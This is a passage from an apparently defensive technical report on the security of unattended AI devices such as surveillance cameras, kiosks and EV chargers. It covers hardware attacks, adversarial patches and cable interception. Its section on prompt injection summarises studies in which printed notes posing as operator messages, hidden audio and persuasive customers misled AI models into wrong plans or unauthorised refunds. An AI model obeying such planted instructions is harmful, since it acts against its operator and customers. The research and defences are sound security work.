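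Hackaday's *Surveillance Camera Security?* (2026) describes a hard-coded key that the researcher Micah Lee found in the copied software and that Flock's cameras may have shared. Lee presumed, but did not test, that anyone who knew a Flock camera's hardware address could use the key to get information about that camera. Hackaday also emphasizes that the camera runs Android 8.1, a 2017 version that Google no longer supports. This is weaker evidence of a vulnerability, because Castaldo says Flock writes its own security patches for the system, and the version number doesn't show whether it has done so.

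### How severity scores treat touch

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to rate the severity of a security flaw, on a scale from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the base score adds an impact score to an exploitability score. The exploitability score is 8.22 multiplied by four factors: the attack's route, its complexity, the privileges it needs, and whether a user must cooperate. The route factor is 0.85 if the attacker can work across a network and 0.20 if the attacker must touch the device.

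One of the flaws in Flock's May advisory shows how a need for physical access lowers a severity score. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-47824* (2025) lists the unencrypted storage of code as a physical attack of high complexity with a small loss of confidentiality. The exploitability score is therefore 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.52, and the impact score is 6.42 × 0.22, or about 1.41. The sum rounds up to 2.0, which is rated "low". The same flaw would score 3.7 if it could be exploited over a network.

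Under CVSS v3.1, an attack that takes complete control of a device with no special difficulty scores 9.8 if it works over a network and 6.8 if it requires physical access. Even if the damage spreads to other systems, a physical attack scores at most 7.6, below the 9.0 threshold for "critical". The score does not depend on how many people pass the device each day.

This discount makes sense for a server in a locked room. Attacking a kiosk also requires physical access, but people can get that access more often than the discount implies. An operator can recalculate a CVSS score for its own surroundings. If it treats the cabinet as open to the public, it could enter the route as local access, which raises the score for complete takeover to 8.4. A bigger problem is that CVSS scores one flaw at a time. If a thief reads a shared key out of one camera and the key then works from anywhere, using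 the key is a network attack and needs its own score.

Not all of Flock's flaws received low scores. Another flaw in its software left administrative functions open without a login, and NVD's *CVE-2025-59403* (2025), the US government's record of it, classes it as an exposed dangerous function. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, scored it 9.8, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-59403*. A physical attack cannot score that high, so CISA did not accept that this flaw required physical access. Flock could fairly answer that its cameras are normally on a private mobile network that can't be reached from the internet, but the Condor cameras were also on one until the carrier moved them.

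### Protections and where each one stops

The cheapest protection is to disable the debugging ports before the device leaves the factory. Many processors contain fuses that the manufacturer can burn to disable the port permanently. A manufacturer that needs the port for repairs can instead lock it behind a cryptographic response that differs for each unit. Neither measure stops someone from removing the storage chip and reading it directly.

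Secure boot guards against altered software. The processor contains a small program that nobody can rewrite and, in its fuses, a fingerprint of the manufacturer's public key. The rest of the device relies on the keys and checks in this hardware, which is called the root of trust. At power-on, the program checks the signature of the bootloader, the bootloader checks the operating system, and the operating system should check the applications and the models. Each stage starts the next only if the signature is valid, so the device will not start if a thief writes new software onto the storage chip.

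Flock's AI computer lacked this chain. CVELogic's *flocksafety CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (15)* includes one entry for a unit that shipped with secure boot disabled, scored 7.3, and another for an unlocked bootloader, scored 7.5. Both scores exceed 6.8, the maximum for a flaw that requires physical access and affects only the device, so whoever scored them judged either that attackers had another way in or that the damage could extend beyond the device.

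Secure boot accepts any software the manufacturer signed, even if it has vulnerabilities. Without rollback protection, that includes old versions whose vulnerabilities are public. Secure boot also leaves the software readable, because a signature proves where a file came from but does not encrypt it. Attackers can also make the hardware itself malfunction. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) briefly disturbed the supply voltage of Nvidia's Tegra X2, the processor on the Jetson TX2 computer for embedded AI. This re-enabled a test bootloader that the fuses should have disabled, which let them gain the highest privileges on the chip and extract keys that protect later stages of the start-up. Nobody can patch a program that is fixed in silicon, so the remedy for such a flaw is a newer chip.

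Storage encryption protects a device's contents only if the key is stored elsewhere. In the stolen Flock camera, the key was in an unencrypted part of the same storage, so anyone who copied the whole chip got both the data and the key. It is safer to keep the key inside the processor or a separate security chip that releases it only after secure boot has verified the software, because a copied storage chip then can't be decrypted on its own.

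Unlike a laptop, an unattended device has nobody to type a password after a power cut, so it must unlock itself. If a thief steals the whole machine and switches it on, it will decrypt its own storage, and only the software's access controls will then protect the data. A single open maintenance mode makes the encryption useless. If the key travels from a separate security chip to the processor, an attacker may also be able to read it from the wires between them, which is a reason to prefer a root of trust inside the processor. A thief cannot recover data that the device has already erased, and deleting clips promptly would have helped Flock more than a stronger cipher.

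If these protections fail, giving each unit its own key limits the damage, as the calculation for the 5,000 example chargers showed. It does not protect the unit that was stolen. The security chip can generate the key at the factory and keep the private half permanently inside, while the operator's platform stores only the public half. The platform should also restrict each key to what that device needs, such as uploading its own images, and cancel the key when a unit disappears. Hackaday notes that if devices share a key and the operator cannot update each one separately, it may have to choose between leaving a leaked key in use and switching off its network.

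Payment terminals go further and destroy their secrets when someone opens them, as their certification rules (covered with the other standards) require. A battery-powered circuit monitors switches and a fine mesh of wires around the sensitive parts. If a switch opens or a wire breaks, the circuit erases the keys, even with the mains power off. In July 2026, the terminal maker Verifone introduced tamper detection that works without a mesh. *Protecting the unattended* (Laszig, 2026) describes how radio pulses record a reference pattern of the terminal and its surroundings, which the terminal compares with later patterns. If something has physically changed, the terminal may erase its data and refuse payments until an authorised technician resets it. This description comes from the company and includes no figures for false alarms.

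Whether the method suits a pole or a charger depends on how often it gives false alarms. If each of 5,000 devices wiped itself by mistake once in ten years, the operator would send out a technician 500 times a year, more than once a day. Wind, frost and passing lorries make false alarms more likely outdoors. A vandal's hard kick might also trigger erasure and disable a machine that would otherwise have survived. A reasonable compromise is to erase keys only when someone breaches the small module that holds them, and to send only an alert when someone opens the outer door.

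### Copying the model

The storage stolen from the Flock camera held its AI detection models. Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera* reports that WIRED, which analysed the data with 404 Media, ran the models on its own test footage, and they detected a person in a simple selfie. This step required no special equipment, and anyone who wanted to hide from the cameras could now practise at home. The detector already makes mistakes that would interest such a person, such as taking an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag for a number plate in the recovered data.

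Even if the files had been properly encrypted, a determined thief could still have measured the processor's power consumption and electromagnetic field while it ran the model. Both vary slightly with the numbers the processor handles, and researchers have recovered models from these variations.

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered the structure of neural networks running on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for running models on devices. They placed an electromagnetic probe over the chip and recorded its emissions with an oscilloscope while it ran a model. For each layer in turn, they ran many candidate configurations on the same kind of chip and kept the one whose emissions fitted best. They recovered the type, size and other settings of the layers with 99.91 percent accuracy, at roughly three hours a layer. A network of 50 layers would take a little over six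 days.

This reveals a model's design but not its weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. An attacker can use the design to train a similar network and prepare misleading inputs with it, but the design would be of little use to a competitor who wanted the product itself.

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that recovered weights from realistic image-recognition networks running on Nvidia's Jetson Nano. For each possible value of an unknown weight, the attack predicts how the device's emissions should vary over many known inputs, then compares the predictions with measurements. The value that matches best is probably the right one, and the attack moves on to the next weight. The effort grows with the number of weights, so a small detector is a far easier target than a language model with billions of them.

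Neither experiment would work in a car park at night, because both need the device on a laboratory bench for a long time. Buying a second-hand device makes that possible. For most manufacturers this is still a distant worry, because a thief will not measure emissions for a week to obtain a file that lies unencrypted on a memory card. It becomes relevant once the file is well protected and valuable enough. Then the manufacturer can add random noise or shuffle the order of the calculations, which slows them somewhat, or keep the valuable model on a server. Because of Flock's split, anyone who copied the camera got the detector but not the software that reads plates.

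### Altering the model

An attacker may prefer to change the model and put the device back. A modified detector could overlook one particular vehicle and otherwise work normally, so the operator would see nothing unusual in its reports. On a device without secure boot, installing the modified model only requires write access to the storage. Making such a specific change takes some skill, but an attacker with a copy of the model has unlimited time to practise.

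An attacker can also damage a model in memory while it runs. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges, and rapidly accessing one row of cells over and over can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports eight such flips on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation graphics card. A single flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent.

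One bit can do this because of how computers store fractions. In the common 16-bit format, some of the bits hold an exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into 32,768, an error large enough to overwhelm the calculations in later layers. Models on small devices often use 8-bit whole numbers instead, which have no exponent, so they are less vulnerable but can still be attacked. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, calculated which bits would do most harm to an 8-bit network. Flipping 13 of its 93 million bits reduced its accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 percent, whereas 100 random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point. An attacker needs the weights to choose those 13 bits, so a thief who has copied the model is much better placed to sabotage it.

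Hardware attacks can also make chatbots give users faulty and dangerous answers, according to research reported in October in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026).

Rowhammer should rank low among the threats to an unattended device. In the Toronto GPUHammer experiment, the attacker's own program ran on the same graphics card as the model, and a stranger cannot do that on a kiosk that runs only signed software. The experiment also produced no bit flips on two other Nvidia cards. The standard defense is memory that detects and corrects single-bit errors, which slowed the A6000 by up to about 10 percent.

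The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends both signing and encrypting the model file, which address different parts of the problem. A signature lets the device reject a replaced or edited model, but only if genuine software checks it every time the model loads, since someone could change the file after installation. A check at loading can't detect bits that flip afterwards, so the device can also recompute the hash of the weights in memory at intervals, which takes well under a second for a 100-megabyte vision model.

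Encryption forces a thief to extract a key or measure the device's emissions before getting a usable copy of the model. To tie the model to each of 5,000 units, the manufacturer can encrypt it once and send each unit the model's key, encrypted with that unit's own key. Individual keys limit the damage from a stolen model less than they do for a stolen charger identity, because revoking a unit's key does not recover a model that has already leaked.

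## Misleading the device through its camera, microphone and screen

An attacker can also mislead a device without opening it, by presenting a printed pattern, a recorded sound or a well-chosen sentence to the camera or microphone that customers use. Secure boot and encryption do not prevent this, because the device is still running the software its manufacturer signed.

### Finding an input that fools a model

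Developers train a model by adjusting its weights in small steps that reduce its error on a set of examples. An attacker can turn the procedure around by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input in small steps that increase the error. For a picture x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ that

maximises L(f(x + δ), y), while no pixel value changes by more than ε.

Here f is the model, L measures its error, and ε limits the change to a size people won't notice. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as another car's number plate, instead minimises the error measured against that answer.

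A change to an image can be too small to see and still affect a model's output. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, attribute this to neural networks responding almost linearly to their input, so that many tiny changes add up. A colour picture of 384 by 384 pixels contains 442,368 values. Suppose a sum inside the model gives each value a weight of 0.01, positive or negative, and the attacker changes each value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every change has the sign that raises the sum, the sum rises by 442,368 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 44. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by less than 0.1.

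An attacker on the street has to change the scene itself, because they can't edit the image between the camera and the model. They usually add a patch, which can have any colours but covers only a small part of the view. Printing and photographing weaken the patch, because printers can't reproduce every colour and lenses blur fine detail. Distance also shrinks the pattern, a slanted view distorts it, and sun or shade changes its brightness. Attackers therefore design the patch to maximise the model's average error over many simulated distances, angles and light levels. The resulting shapes tend to be coarser, so they survive these changes better but are easier for people to spot.

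Calculating the steps directly requires the model's weights, for example from a stolen device. Without the weights, the attacker can query the real system many times, or make a pattern for a similar model and hope it also works on the real one.

### Number plates, traffic signs and faces

Kalidasu and Ganapathy attacked an open-source number-plate reader with a patterned frame that surrounds the plate without covering it. They computed the pattern from 240 photographs of one car, and a print shop produced the frame for about $50. In photographs taken from many positions in sunlight, at dusk and at night, the frame cut correct readings by 49 percent overall and by 60 percent in full sun. A second frame, designed to make the software read a plate that differed in two characters, succeeded in 13.8 percent of the pictures. Inserting the first frame into pictures digitally cut correct readings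 by 72.5 percent, which gives a rough idea of how much weaker the attack was in the real world.

The attack cost less than $100, and commercial AI coding tools wrote all the code. Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that the frame is legal in Texas, so the police there might have no grounds to remove it. The 13.8 percent impersonation rate is low for a driver who wants to escape every bill, but each success could send the bill to an innocent person.

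The experiment covered one car, one plate and one plate reader whose weights the attackers had. At night under a camera flash, the frame increased correct readings by 35 percent, probably because the reflective plate stood out and the frame helped the software find it. The experiment didn't include the infrared lamps that many roadside cameras use to light up plates, so the frame might do little against those cameras after dark.

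Experiments on traffic signs show a similar gap between results in the laboratory and on the road. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes printed patches on the edges of signs that fooled a recognition model nearly 80 percent of the time when the attackers had full access to the model, but less often at longer distances. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests of published attacks against commercial systems for cars. The attacks always succeeded against some functions, but their overall success rate was much lower than academic work had suggested.

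One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign must succeed in every picture until the car has passed. If a patch hides the sign in 80 percent of pictures and the results are independent, the chance of hiding it in ten pictures in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. In practice, the attacker's chances are better because successive pictures resemble one another. Memory helps an attacker who uses a fake sign, because a single misreading may be enough. A roadside camera that photographs each car several times gains the same protection against hiding, but its designers should require several matching readings before accepting a plate, to guard against a single misreading.

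*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) demonstrates patterns on a phone screen that help a person avoid face recognition by a real camera. The attacker doesn't need access to the camera's model. Unlike a printed pattern, the phone's picture and brightness can be changed on the spot, and there are no printed colours to match. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses a nineteenth-century optical illusion against face recognition and lists biometric kiosks among the exposed systems. The equipment fits in a laptop bag. The researchers tested the attack with faces on a laptop screen, not with living people, so its success at a real kiosk is uncertain.

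### Instructions from strangers

An attacker can mislead a language model with plain words, without the mathematics needed to fool an image classifier. An assistant receives its developer's instructions and the customer's words as one stream of text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which of them has authority. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. At a kiosk with a keyboard, the attacker types the instruction.

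At a kiosk with a microphone, an attacker can speak harmful commands aloud. Speech recognition doesn't filter them out, because, as *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) points out, it transcribes harmful commands as accurately as harmless ones. Small alterations to a recording can also make the recogniser transcribe words nobody spoke. Some newer models process sound directly, without a transcript. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) describes instructions hidden in speech or music for such models. An operator who reads only transcripts would have trouble noticing this attack.

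The camera is a third route for attacks. A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text, so it can read a note that someone holds up or leaves in view. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets, and asked three models to plan a robot arm's next move. Each picture included a printed note. They combined 20 hostile notes with three table layouts and three wordings of the command, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 1,800 attacks per model.

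The attacks succeeded in 27.0 percent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes with a friendly greeting and notes that looked like ordinary labels never produced the wrong action. Notes disguised as messages from an operator or a safety system misled GPT-4o and Gemini in 57 to 80 percent of trials, depending on the command. The models only wrote plans in these trials, so no robot moved.

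Spelling out the sorting rule in the command made the attacks more successful, apparently because it gave the notes a rule to replace. For Gemini, the success rate rose from 21.3 percent with the simplest command to 41.2 percent. In 99.9 percent of successful attacks, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note. The models had read the text and treated it as a valid order, so a clearer camera picture would not have helped.

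Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, put a camera on a small vehicle and reported success rates of 80 to 98 percent across six models from around 2024. They counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained the attacker's chosen word, so an answer that quoted the attacker's note and rejected it could also count. Their measurements of distance and angle are more useful. Success against GPT-4o fell from 93 percent at one metre to 36 percent at five, and from 93 percent when viewed from the front to 12 percent at 60 degrees. Darkness made less difference. Earlier, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used misleading signs against drone and driving software and a real robotic vehicle.

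*Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on more than 200 photographs from smart glasses. The large Qwen3-VL-235B followed the planted text in 67 percent of cases at one metre and 29 percent at 2.5 metres. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 12 and 2 percent. Bigger models were generally easier to mislead, so an operator can't assume an upgrade will solve the problem. The researchers also tried notes in a foreign language, which the device's user might not understand.

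A kiosk camera is typically about a metre from the customer, the range at which these attacks work best. A handwritten note is less likely to work on a camera mounted on a pole, though a larger sign would make up for some of the distance. The example charger's parking camera uses an ordinary image recogniser, which doesn't follow written instructions. If the operator replaced it with a vision-language model, an attacker could give it instructions on a sheet of paper left on a dashboard.

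Customers may also argue with the assistant. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, wrote 100 messages to talk customer-service assistants into refunds, discounts and other unauthorised favours. The success rate was about 56 percent for airline support, 28 percent for a hotel front desk, and 2 to 6 percent for a healthcare portal, a housing service and a second-hand marketplace. Adjusted for setting, the rates ranged from 6.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5 percent for DeepSeek v3.2. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, two of the five models tested, judged only the first reply. The assistants had no tools, so the rates measure how often they agreed to requests, not how much money was lost.

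Even the lowest rate is too high for a large fleet. The example operator has 50,000 charging sessions a day. If one driver in a thousand tries to trick the assistant and 6.5 percent of them succeed, they trick it about three times a day.

### Pranks on ordering assistants

The best-known misuse of a public voice assistant involved prank orders rather than prompt injection. *How Taco Bell's AI Drive-Thru Became a Viral Sensation* (Stone, August 2025) reports that Taco Bell's ordering system, then in more than 500 locations, had processed prank orders such as one for 18,000 cups of water and had repeatedly prompted customers to add more drinks. United Nations University's *A Bold Leap into AI and a Quick Course Correction* reports that the system had handled 2 million orders and that the glitches, delays and jokes led the company to reconsider where people do better than AI.

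The customer's order was ordinary except for its absurd quantity. A limit on quantities in the ordering software would have stopped it, however well the model understood speech. Taco Bell kept the technology, and by the end of June 2026 it was in more than 890 restaurants in 38 states, according to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Taco Bell Expands Voice AI at US Drive-Thrus*.

At the burger chain Wendy's, by contrast, a customer used a similar order to reach an employee, as Bjella (2026) recounts in *Man Goes To Wendy's. Then He Orders 10,000 Cups Of Water*. If the transfer was automatic, it was a sensible response, but it also shows that people will deliberately trigger a safeguard to get past the machine.

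Viral stories about hijacked assistants are poor evidence. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports that posts about a McDonald's assistant writing computer code were probably fraudulent, and that the restaurant chain Chipotle said a similar post about its own bot was photoshopped. But users did get Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus to act outside its role between late 2025 and early 2026. Some used it as a free general chatbot, and in one researcher's test it listed places to get dangerous chemicals. According to users, Amazon had relied on a simple keyword filter.

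People can also tie up a voice agent with irrelevant questions, which *Aegis* (2026) lists as a form of resource abuse. The operator pays for each answer if the model runs on a remote server. If the model runs on the device, the main harm is that other customers have to wait.

### What one customer leaves for the next

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, because inference doesn't change its weights. An assistant seems to remember a conversation because the surrounding software stores it and resends it to the model with each new question. Whether one customer's data reaches the next customer therefore depends on that software.

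A session at a charger with an assistant may include a voice recording, a transcript, camera pictures, the car's battery level and a loyalty account. It may also include the driver's destination, if the driver asked how much charge the trip needs. A stranger who obtained this data would know who had just left, in which direction and perhaps for how long.

If a prankster's instructions stay in the stored conversation, the model will read them again before it answers the next driver, and it might then give a false price or recommend a fraudulent payment site. Clearing the session after each driver prevents this and also keeps one driver's data from leaking to the next.

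A driver's conversation with a charging station may take one minute while the charging takes 25, and most drivers spend the rest of the time in a shop. If the software treats both as one session, anyone who steps up to the screen can continue the absent driver's conversation. The conversation should end after a short silence, or when the camera no longer detects the person, while charging continues. The driver should have to present the same card or phone to see anything personal again.

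Deleting stored items one at a time is unreliable because a later update may add an item that the deletion list omits. It is safer to run each conversation in a fresh process with its own memory and destroy that process at the end. The software should also clear any leftover data when it starts, in case a power cut interrupted the previous conversation. A short time limit protects privacy but is hard on people who speak slowly or use assistive devices, so the screen should show a prompt before the conversation closes.

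Keefner's (2026) checklist for the kiosk trade recommends that operators isolate and clear every session, and that they log prompts, responses and tool calls for audits. Both recommendations make sense, but the log keeps a copy of what the device deletes after each session. Operators should store the log off the device, where the assistant cannot search it, and delete it on a schedule.

The company that supplies the assistant may hold another copy. Mondaq's *The Chatbot On The Witness Stand* describes a US lawsuit in which a restaurant customer alleges that ConverseNow, which supplied the voice system for telephone orders, recorded her personal and payment information without her consent. The court let the case proceed, partly because ConverseNow could allegedly use such data to improve its services, but has not decided whether the claims are true.

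### Limits inside and outside the model

When Samarakoon and colleagues told the models to ignore strangers' instructions, the attack success rate fell to 0.3 percent for Gemini but only to 6.7 percent for GPT-4o. When the same model was asked to check its plan in a separate request, the rate was 2.9 percent for Gemini and 4.1 percent for GPT-4o. Covering all text in the picture before the model received it stopped every attack in 5,400 trials, but a kiosk that has to read tickets or parking permits can't use this method.

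Filters that remove only suspicious text keep more of the useful text but miss more attacks. Li and colleagues used a second language model to rate each piece of text in a picture and blurred the suspicious ones. On the three tasks where Qwen3-VL-235B had followed the planted text every time, this reduced the rate to between 11 and 16 percent. Ling and colleagues found that filters for suspicious keywords let many attacks through, because a hostile note can be written without those keywords.

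Patterns that fool image recognition need different filters. Kalidasu and Ganapathy expect that compressing and re-sharpening pictures, or capping unusually strong signals inside the model, would stop simple patterns like theirs, but they didn't test either defence. Operators should use all of these measures because they reduce the number of successful attacks, but none is a reason to give the model more power.

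The stronger protection is to limit what a misled model can do. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises that AI agents should be able to reach only the systems, data and commands they need. In an ordering kiosk, the model might turn speech into a request in a fixed format, such as one item and a quantity. An ordinary program then checks the item against the menu, refuses quantities above a maximum and looks up the price itself, so nobody can get a discount by misleading the model.

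Fixed rules like these catch impossible requests but not false ones. An order for two coffees that nobody wants will pass, so the customer should confirm the total before paying. A low maximum also blocks some real orders. If the limit is ten drinks, a sports team that wants fifteen has to speak to a person.

A second sensor helps when a camera's mistake would cost someone money. The example charger's parking camera may report that a car is blocking the bay without charging, but the charger can detect whether a cable is connected and power is flowing. If the two disagree, the software should not act on the camera alone. The second sensor must work differently, since two cameras with the same model will probably be misled by the same pattern.

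Kiosks that recognise faces usually add a liveness check, which looks for signs that a real person, rather than a photograph or screen, is in front of the camera. In the *Ghost Attack* tests, some of these checks wrongly rejected genuine faces at rates approaching 6.67 percent. At a kiosk with 1,000 users a day, up to 67 people would need another way to identify themselves. If a card or phone is good enough for them, the operator should ask whether the kiosk needs face recognition at all.

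Handing difficult cases to a person is the usual last resort. In a 2025 study quoted in The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion*, mystery shoppers found that employees stepped in during 22 percent of 120 visits to three chains with voice ordering. That share may be falling. The burger chain Checkers & Rally's, which takes 1.1 million voice-AI orders a month, has halved the number that need staff since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). Burger King is building an option to order from a person from the start, after some customers drove off to avoid talking to a bot (Entrepreneur's *Burger King Is Rethinking AI Drive-Thrus*).

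All of these restaurants have employees in the building, but a charger has only a telephone line. If one in ten of the example operator's 50,000 daily drivers talks to the assistant and 22 percent of those conversations need a person, staff would take 1,100 calls a day, or 55 hours of work at three minutes each. An attacker could also flood the line, so the operator should limit the number of calls from each charger. The people who answer also need limits on what they can do, because a caller can deceive them too.

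### What the example charger's assistant may do

The table applies these limits to the example charger. The assistant can help with most things a driver asks, but every action with consequences goes through a route that doesn't depend on the model.

| The driver asks about | The assistant may | It can never trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the plug | Give steps from an approved text | A change in power or in the plug's lock |
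| The price | Read out the tariff from the operator's platform | A discount or a different tariff |
| Starting or stopping | Point to the card reader or the stop button | The start or stop itself |
| Faster charging | Explain that the site shares its power | Any message to the load scheduler |
| A refund or parking complaint | Connect the driver to the operator's staff | A refund, a fine or its cancellation |
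| Paying by phone | Point to the payment code the operator has signed | A code or web address of its own |
| Another driver | Decline | A search of accounts, plates or past sessions |

To enforce the last column, the manufacturer should run the assistant as a separate program with no connection to the scheduler or the payment system. The program receives a read-only copy of the tariff, the charger's status and any fault code. A successful prompt injection then lets the attacker control only what the assistant says.

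A manipulated assistant could still do harm by quoting a false price or telling a driver that a damaged cable is safe. Ordinary software should therefore insert every price into the spoken answer, and the screen should show the same figure from the same source. For smoke, heat or a damaged cable, the charger should play a fixed message that directs the driver to the emergency stop, which must work even when the assistant fails.

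Although stopping a charging session is safer than starting one, letting the assistant do it by voice would allow anyone within earshot to interrupt a stranger's charge. A recording played from a passing car could do the same. To use the physical button, a prankster has to stand at the charger.

Purchases would need another row in the table. Electric Era plans to let drivers buy things through the assistant in its charger. The assistant could safely fill a basket if the driver confirms the items and the total on a payment terminal whose display the assistant can't change.

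## Attacks through the charging cable, the network and the operator's platform

Keeping the assistant away from power and price controls helps only if nobody can send the charger false commands by another route. Two such routes have to stay open for the charger to work, because the car sends it messages through the plug and the operator's platform sends them over the network.

### The plug as a network port

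Most fast chargers in Europe, and many in North America, use the Combined Charging System (CCS). When a driver plugs in, the car and the charger form a small computer network over the cable, using a technique first developed for sending internet traffic over household wiring. The car reports its battery's limits and repeatedly requests a certain current throughout the session. The charger adjusts its output to match and reports the voltage and current it is supplying.

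Anyone with access to the plug can reach any program on the charger that accepts connections over the charging cable. Perry (2025), in *Electric Charger Research*, used a development kit to show how a remote-login service can be exposed this way by accident.

The following May, a similar mistake came to light in a commercial charger, the XCharge C6. According to GCVE (2026), the charger's remote-management service was reachable through the charging connector and accepted a default administrator login. Someone who plugged in a malicious device could have taken full control of the charger. Lionel Saposnik of the security company SaiFlow reported the flaw, CVE-2026-9039, to CISA, which knew of no attack that had used it. XCharge says its update has reached every affected charger.

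NVD's *CVE-2026-9039 Detail* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.6 under CVSS version 4.0, higher than any physical attack can score under version 3.1. Version 4.0 rates the effects on connected systems separately, and CISA rated those effects at the highest level.

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-9038* describes a second flaw in the same charger, which closing the login service did not fix. The flaw is in the software that processes signals from the charging interface. Overlong message fields could corrupt the software's memory and let an attacker run their own code. A manufacturer cannot switch this software off as it can a login service, because the charger has to read messages from every car. The software should therefore check the length of every field, run with few privileges, and have no direct access to the payment software or the platform's keys.

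### Intercepting the cable from outside

At the start of a CCS session, the charger sends the car an encryption key for their shared network in unencrypted form. The cable acts as an unintended antenna, so the signal carrying the key also travels beyond the cable.

Szakály, Martinovic and colleagues (2026, *DCeption*) built radio equipment that could read and alter messages on the charging cable without touching it. It worked reliably from 1.5 metres away in the laboratory, and they expect better antennas to extend the range. The radio hardware cost about $3,500, and they estimate that a cheaper model would cut this to about $400.

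The attack takes place when the car looks for the charger's address on the new network. The messages for this step are unprotected, and the car accepts the first answer it receives. If the attacker's answer arrives first, the car connects to the attacker, who opens a second connection to the real charger and passes messages between the two. From the timing of 2,750 such exchanges recorded at public chargers, the researchers calculated that their equipment could beat 85 percent of chargers at the first attempt. With some refinements, the attack worked reliably on chargers from four unrelated manufacturers.

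Encryption did not prevent the attack, because CCS devices that can use TLS also accept unencrypted sessions so that older cars and chargers still work. The attacker can tell each side that the other is an old device, and both then continue without encryption. The researchers did this with a commercial charger and a test device that imitated a car, both of which would otherwise have used TLS.

The researchers then changed the messages that control power. One car's dashboard showed a charging power above 900 kilowatts while the car was receiving about 40. The car kept charging, so it evidently relied on its own sensors for safety, but the discrepancy should have made it stop the session. Lowering the requested current slowed charging in both cars they tested. Neither the driver nor the operator could easily distinguish this from slow charging caused by a cold battery or a busy site.

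In the most dangerous test, a nearly fully charged car was requesting 64 amperes. The researchers raised the request to the charger's maximum, and 124 amperes flowed. The car cut its request almost to zero, but the attack equipment hid this from the charger. After 17 seconds the charger stopped, probably because the car had disconnected its battery or signalled over a separate wire that the radio attack doesn't reach.

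At roughly 370 volts, the car took in about 0.2 kilowatt-hours in that time, enough to drive a kilometre or so. One attempt like this wouldn't overfill a battery, but a high current is a concern at the end of charging, when the cells tolerate it least. A 400-kilowatt charger could deliver far more current than the 50-kilowatt unit in the test.

### Why so few cables are encrypted

*Current Affairs* (Szakály, Köhler and Martinovic, 2024), an earlier survey by the same group, shows that an attacker would rarely need to remove the encryption. The group took a portable box that imitates a car to 325 public fast chargers in Britain, Switzerland, Hungary and Croatia. The box set up a session, recorded what the charger offered, and ended the session before any power flowed.

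Only 12 percent of the chargers offered TLS, and about half of those did so as the standard requires. Every charger accepted unencrypted sessions. None supported the newest version of the standard, ISO 15118-20, which requires encryption and proof of identity from both car and charger. All the modems came from Qualcomm, and 62 percent ran firmware more than ten years old.

Some of the encryption that did exist was left over from development. One manufacturer's chargers all had the same certificate, which had expired in 2013, before the factory built them. Another manufacturer's chargers sent out the data needed to decrypt their own sessions, a debugging aid accidentally left in the production version.

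More recent figures from Germany are somewhat better. *Market-Analysis-Driven Methodology for Assessing Charging Station Cybersecurity* (2026) extrapolates from measurements to about half of the country's charging stations and estimates that 27.4 percent of them have TLS. The two studies cover different countries and select their chargers differently, so the rise from 12 percent is not clear evidence of a trend.

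The German researchers and Szakály and colleagues both conclude that operators mostly switch on TLS when they introduce Plug and Charge, a service that requires it and lets the car identify itself and pay automatically. Weak hardware is not the main obstacle. The German researchers found that chargers from the same product family differed in their use of TLS, and that some newer versions lacked it. Szakály and colleagues found that Alpitronic's chargers used TLS for the operator Ionity but not for other operators.

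The price of the certificates isn't prohibitive either. The survey lists a one-time fee of €3,900 plus €0.99 per charger per year from Hubject, the main European supplier. The 5,000 example chargers would therefore cost €8,850 in the first year, less than one percent of a day's revenue at full power. The engineering would cost more, but getting cars to trust the certificates is a larger difficulty. A car accepts a charger's certificate only if it already holds the issuer's root certificate, and cars generally receive one only when they join a Plug and Charge network. A car with all the necessary software may therefore still charge without encryption.

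Like a shared secret, a valid certificate stolen from one charger would let an attacker pose as any charger to all the cars that trust the same issuer, because nothing ties the certificate to a particular unit. Cancelling stolen certificates quickly would help only if cars checked for cancellations.

### Protecting the cable

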